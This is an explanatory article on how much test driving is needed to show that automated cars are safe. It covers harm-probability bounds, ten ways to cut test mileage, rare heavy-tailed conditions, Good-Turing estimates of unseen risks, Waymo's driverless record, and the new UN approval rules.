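Putze and colleagues propose adding up every route to the harm:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm, and the sum runs over all combinations. This corrects the three errors, but each probability now needs its own evidence for the particular system. The sum also leaves out unknown triggering conditions, so the bound assumes that harm arises only from identified combinations. The simple distance test had the advantage of counting events from unknown causes too.

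Some of the missing probabilities could come from customers' cars. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a method that reduces each recorded drive to a sequence of manoeuvres. A few coefficients describe the motion in each manoeuvre, which makes the data small enough to send wirelessly. They aim to build a statistical model of how often particular scenarios occur in ordinary traffic, but in 2024 they had not yet decided how to represent the correlations between the scenarios' features.

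### The distance for fatal crashes

For deaths, the same formula gives a distance no test fleet can drive before release. Koopman (2023) cites an American average of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles in 2019. Automated cars would have to drive 270 million miles (435 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

This figure depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, lists rates from 0.51 in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina, which correspond to 587 million and 173 million miles. The average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A developer who wants to match a sober driver in a new car has to meet a lower rate, which requires more miles of driving.

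Estimating the death rate takes even more driving than ruling out a high one. The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, quotes its figure of 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. At the average rate, just under 100 people would die over that distance, which is enough deaths to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

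A contributor to the discussion suggests a fleet of 100,000 cars instead of 100, with each car driving an hour a day on 250 days a year. At the same speed, this fleet would need 14 years, which is more manageable, but driving that many cars would no longer be a test before release.

### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposed methods for reducing test driving. They rated ten of these methods on whether the reduction can be quantified, what threatens its validity, what each method still lacks before it can be used, and how much access to the system's internals it requires.

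| Approach | How it could save driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the chances of harm | Permits more frequent hazardous behaviour | The chances may depend on the system |
| Split the hazardous behaviour | Counts a more frequent precursor | The link to the behaviour needs its own evidence |
| Use redundancy | Gives each independent channel an easier target | Channels can fail together |
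| Lower the confidence | Shortens the formula's distance directly | More bad systems pass |
| Test sequentially | Allows the test to continue after an event | Seldom shortens a test without events |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Includes earlier knowledge | No agreed way to quantify that knowledge |
| Choose difficult routes | Produces more events per kilometre | No method yet corrects for the choice |
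| Analyse extreme values | Extrapolates from near events | The result depends on the measure of nearness |
| Replay old recordings | Reuses kilometres already driven | New sensors would have recorded something else |
| Test scenarios | Concentrates on relevant situations | No agreed threshold for coverage |

Splitting the hazardous behaviour is attractive because frequent events are easy to count. Suppose the braking system wrongly predicts a collision once per 1,000 kilometres, and one wrong prediction in a thousand lasts long enough to trigger the brakes. A few tens of thousands of kilometres are enough to measure the first rate. But to show with 95% confidence that no more than one wrong prediction in a thousand leads to braking, the developers need about 3,000 wrong predictions, none of which triggers the brakes, which takes 3 million kilometres of driving. Splitting reduces the driving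 needed only if they can take the wrong predictions from recordings made with an earlier car, and they then have to show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of wrong prediction as the new car would.

Bayesian statistics can shorten the required distance without adding any evidence. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the developers believe about the event rate before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the required distance is 3.0 million kilometres, the same as before. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice when little is known, gives low rates more weight and reduces the distance to 1.9 million kilometres. Because this reduction comes only from the choice of prior, Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include knowledge from earlier vehicles.

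After each event, sequential testing compares how well the data fit an acceptable system and an unacceptable one, and it stops when the evidence is strong enough. It has a similar drawback, because developers can finish sooner than with the simple test at 99% confidence only by accepting at least a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. The method is more useful when events occur, since its rules allow testing to continue.

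Extreme value analysis looks more promising. The developers measure how close the system came to braking needlessly and fit a distribution to the highest values, so they don't have to wait for a needless braking to occur. In earlier studies of collisions, this gave results consistent with accident statistics after much less driving. But the extrapolation assumes that rare events are more extreme versions of common ones. A trained classifier may go a million kilometres without a near miss and then, with high confidence, mistake an unusual trailer for a stopped car.

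Betschinske and colleagues found substantial shortcomings in all ten approaches and concluded that none can fully replace test driving. They describe the ratings as subjective. The negative conclusion is still fairly credible, because Continental, a supplier that would benefit from less test driving, funded and took part in the work.

Standards bodies have partly accepted shorter driving distances. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, which suggests about as much real-world driving for a car that drives itself under some conditions as for one that the driver supervises constantly. The Annex C method would give a far longer distance for the self-driving car.

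### Many rare conditions

Test driving is also used to find and fix weaknesses, but the total rate of hazardous behaviour is not enough to predict progress in doing so. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if real-world surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a very large number of different surprises that are each rare, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make the car acceptably safe.

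One imaginary car has ten unknown triggering conditions and meets each of them once per 100,000 kilometres. Another has 100,000 such conditions and meets each once per billion kilometres. Both cars behave hazardously once per 10,000 kilometres, so a distance test cannot distinguish them. Suppose the developers find and perfectly fix every condition the first time a test car meets it.

| Distance driven | Risk left with ten common conditions | Risk left with 100,000 rare conditions |
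|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 37% | 99.99% |
| 1 million km | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 100 million km | Practically none | 90% |
| 1 billion km | Practically none | 37% |

After a million kilometres, the first team has fixed ten conditions and its car is almost free of these hazards. The second team has fixed about 100 but has removed only 0.1% of the risk.

A real car probably has both kinds of condition. If it had all the conditions in the example, the first million kilometres would halve the rate of hazardous behaviour, and the second million would reduce it by another 0.1%. Developers who extrapolated from the early progress would greatly overestimate the later progress.

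*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) applies the argument to a very generous test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked with 10 million miles of road tests. Of the types of event that each happen once per 100 million miles on average, 37% would not appear in the recordings and 90% would not appear in the road tests. Each type adds negligible risk alone, but together they could cause fatal crashes more often than the target allows.

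Rare events are also a problem for training. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery wins, which are missing from most samples because they are so rare, even though they are too important to leave out. A network may therefore have been trained without examples of the conditions that the test cars never met.

The table is too pessimistic because it assumes that every condition needs a separate repair. A general repair, such as a detector for degraded camera images or a rule to keep more distance from any unstable load, can deal with thousands of conditions at once. Koopman partly agrees, as he expects that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help, and he wants cars to recognise when they are facing something new. There are no published data on whether one repair covers ten rare conditions or ten thousand in any commercial system.

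A car with a heavy tail can also be safe. If the 100,000 conditions together caused one hazardous event per 10 billion kilometres, nobody would need to remove them. A heavy tail becomes a problem when the total rate is too high and no small group of conditions accounts for much of it.

Koopman and Wagner conclude that companies will have to release cars before they are highly confident that the cars are safe. Before release, a company would need to reasonably expect, based on testing and careful engineering, that the car is safe enough. After release, it would have to monitor near misses closely and correct their causes without waiting for crashes. They add that a company must not use the promise of later updates to justify a poor first version. Their proposal seems statistically realistic, but it exposes other road users to some of the risk while the company learns, and it relies heavily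 on the company being honest about near misses.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Developers can estimate from their own records whether they are dealing with a few common conditions or a great many rare ones. The method, known as the Good-Turing estimate, comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a sample contains n observations, and f₁ of them belong to types that occur only once in the sample, then

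P(the next observation is of a new type) ≈ f₁ / n

The reason is that an observation picked at random from the sample has a type not found among the others exactly when that type occurs only once. The chance of this is f₁/n, and the next observation should have roughly the same chance of being a new type.

After a million kilometres, each of the two imaginary cars has met a triggering condition about 100 times, provided that the developers keep recording conditions they have already fixed. The first car has met each of its ten conditions about ten times. None has occurred only once, so the estimate is zero. The second car has met about 100 different conditions, nearly all of them once, so the estimate is close to 100%, and its next hazardous event will almost certainly have a cause that nobody has seen before.

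Multiplying the estimate by the rate of hazardous events gives the rate of hazardous events from unseen conditions. For the second car, that is still about one event per 10,000 kilometres. This comes close to measuring area 3 by how often its scenarios occur rather than how many there are.

In Bosch's lidar study, the experts' list of possible reasons for missed cars has 90 entries, and one reason appears only once, so the estimate is 1/90, or about 1%. This does not mean that the experts found 99% of the lidar's weaknesses, because many entries describe the same scene and so are not independent, and the scenes are a filtered sample of mostly motorway driving. Chance also has a large effect when only one entry is unique, since two or three more would have tripled or quadrupled the estimate.

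The result also depends on how finely people divide the types. "Vehicle dimensions" is one type on the Bosch list. If the experts had distinguished low trailers, tall vans and narrow three-wheelers, they might have found several unique entries in the same scenes. Developers can make the unseen share look small by using broad categories, so they need to set the categories before counting.

Even a careful count applies only to driving like that in the sample. A low estimate from a million kilometres in Arizona can be correct there without applying to snow in Minnesota. Betschinske and colleagues describe a related method by Hauer and colleagues, which calculates the probability that a set of driving data still lacks a scenario type of a given frequency. Its developers warn that collecting more data may never give full coverage if the collection method is inadequate. The count also leaves out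 conditions that occurred but that nobody recognised.

### What driverless mileage shows

Robotaxi fleets have driven far enough for some direct comparisons with human drivers. Waymo has one of the largest records. By September 2025, its cars had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

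This is strong evidence about the average safety of those cars on those roads. The rate includes the effect of conditions that nobody at Waymo had listed, since any that often led to serious crashes would have raised it. Serious injuries are also common enough among human drivers that a difference of this size is hard to explain by chance.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the American average rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, with a 24% chance of causing none. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says it will take about a billion miles to get an answer. He would consider it honest for a company to say that its results look good so far but are not final.

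Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists other reasons for caution. Any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience, and the human rate used for comparison varies widely with the circumstances. The objection about updates is valid, but most updates probably change a car's crash rate only slightly, and others could check this if companies published their figures by software version. A strict reading of the Annex C test would still require the distance to restart from zero after each update.

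An average can also stay good while a particular weakness persists. The school bus violations behind Waymo's recall caused no collisions, so they did not affect its crash rate.

If a fleet has never encountered a condition, its mileage gives only an upper limit on how often the condition occurs. After 127 million miles without an encounter, a developer can be 95% confident that the condition occurs less than once per 42 million miles of the same kind of driving. That limit is reassuring for a single condition, but thousands of such conditions could still add up to a high rate. The limit also no longer applies when the company expands to a city with snow, trams or different road markings.

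### What approval rules require

Existing rules do not use any of these calculations to set a fixed driving distance. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It includes models of an attentive driver to help decide which collisions are preventable in situations such as a cut-in. This approach tests the car's response to specified situations but does not limit the total risk from unspecified ones.

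The regulation and the German ordinance on autonomous vehicles both refer to ISO 21448, but Putze and colleagues found that the standard's clauses on acceptance criteria, analysis and test strategy never require anyone to quantify risk. A manufacturer can apparently comply using qualitative criteria, without calculating τ.

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also fit a data recorder and show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. After release, they must monitor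 and report on the car's performance.

The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UNECE's *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* calls them UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the UN Regulation will bind every party to its treaty that has not objected or declined to apply it. The global regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory, including the United States, is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it into national rules, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot.

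Both versions of the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe enough. The Annex C calculation could form part of one, alongside simulation and track tests, and the authority would have to judge whether the chosen rate, confidence level and routes are reasonable.

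This flexibility avoids requiring hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving before release, but it leaves open how to compare the system with a human driver. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal from May 2026, the United Kingdom suggested that manufacturers should explain how they determine the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver, and accepted that their approaches may differ. One company might compare its car with a model driver in each scenario, and another might define what careful behaviour looks like. Both approaches have to be applied to specific scenarios, so the rules depend largely on monitoring after release for conditions that nobody has yet imagined.
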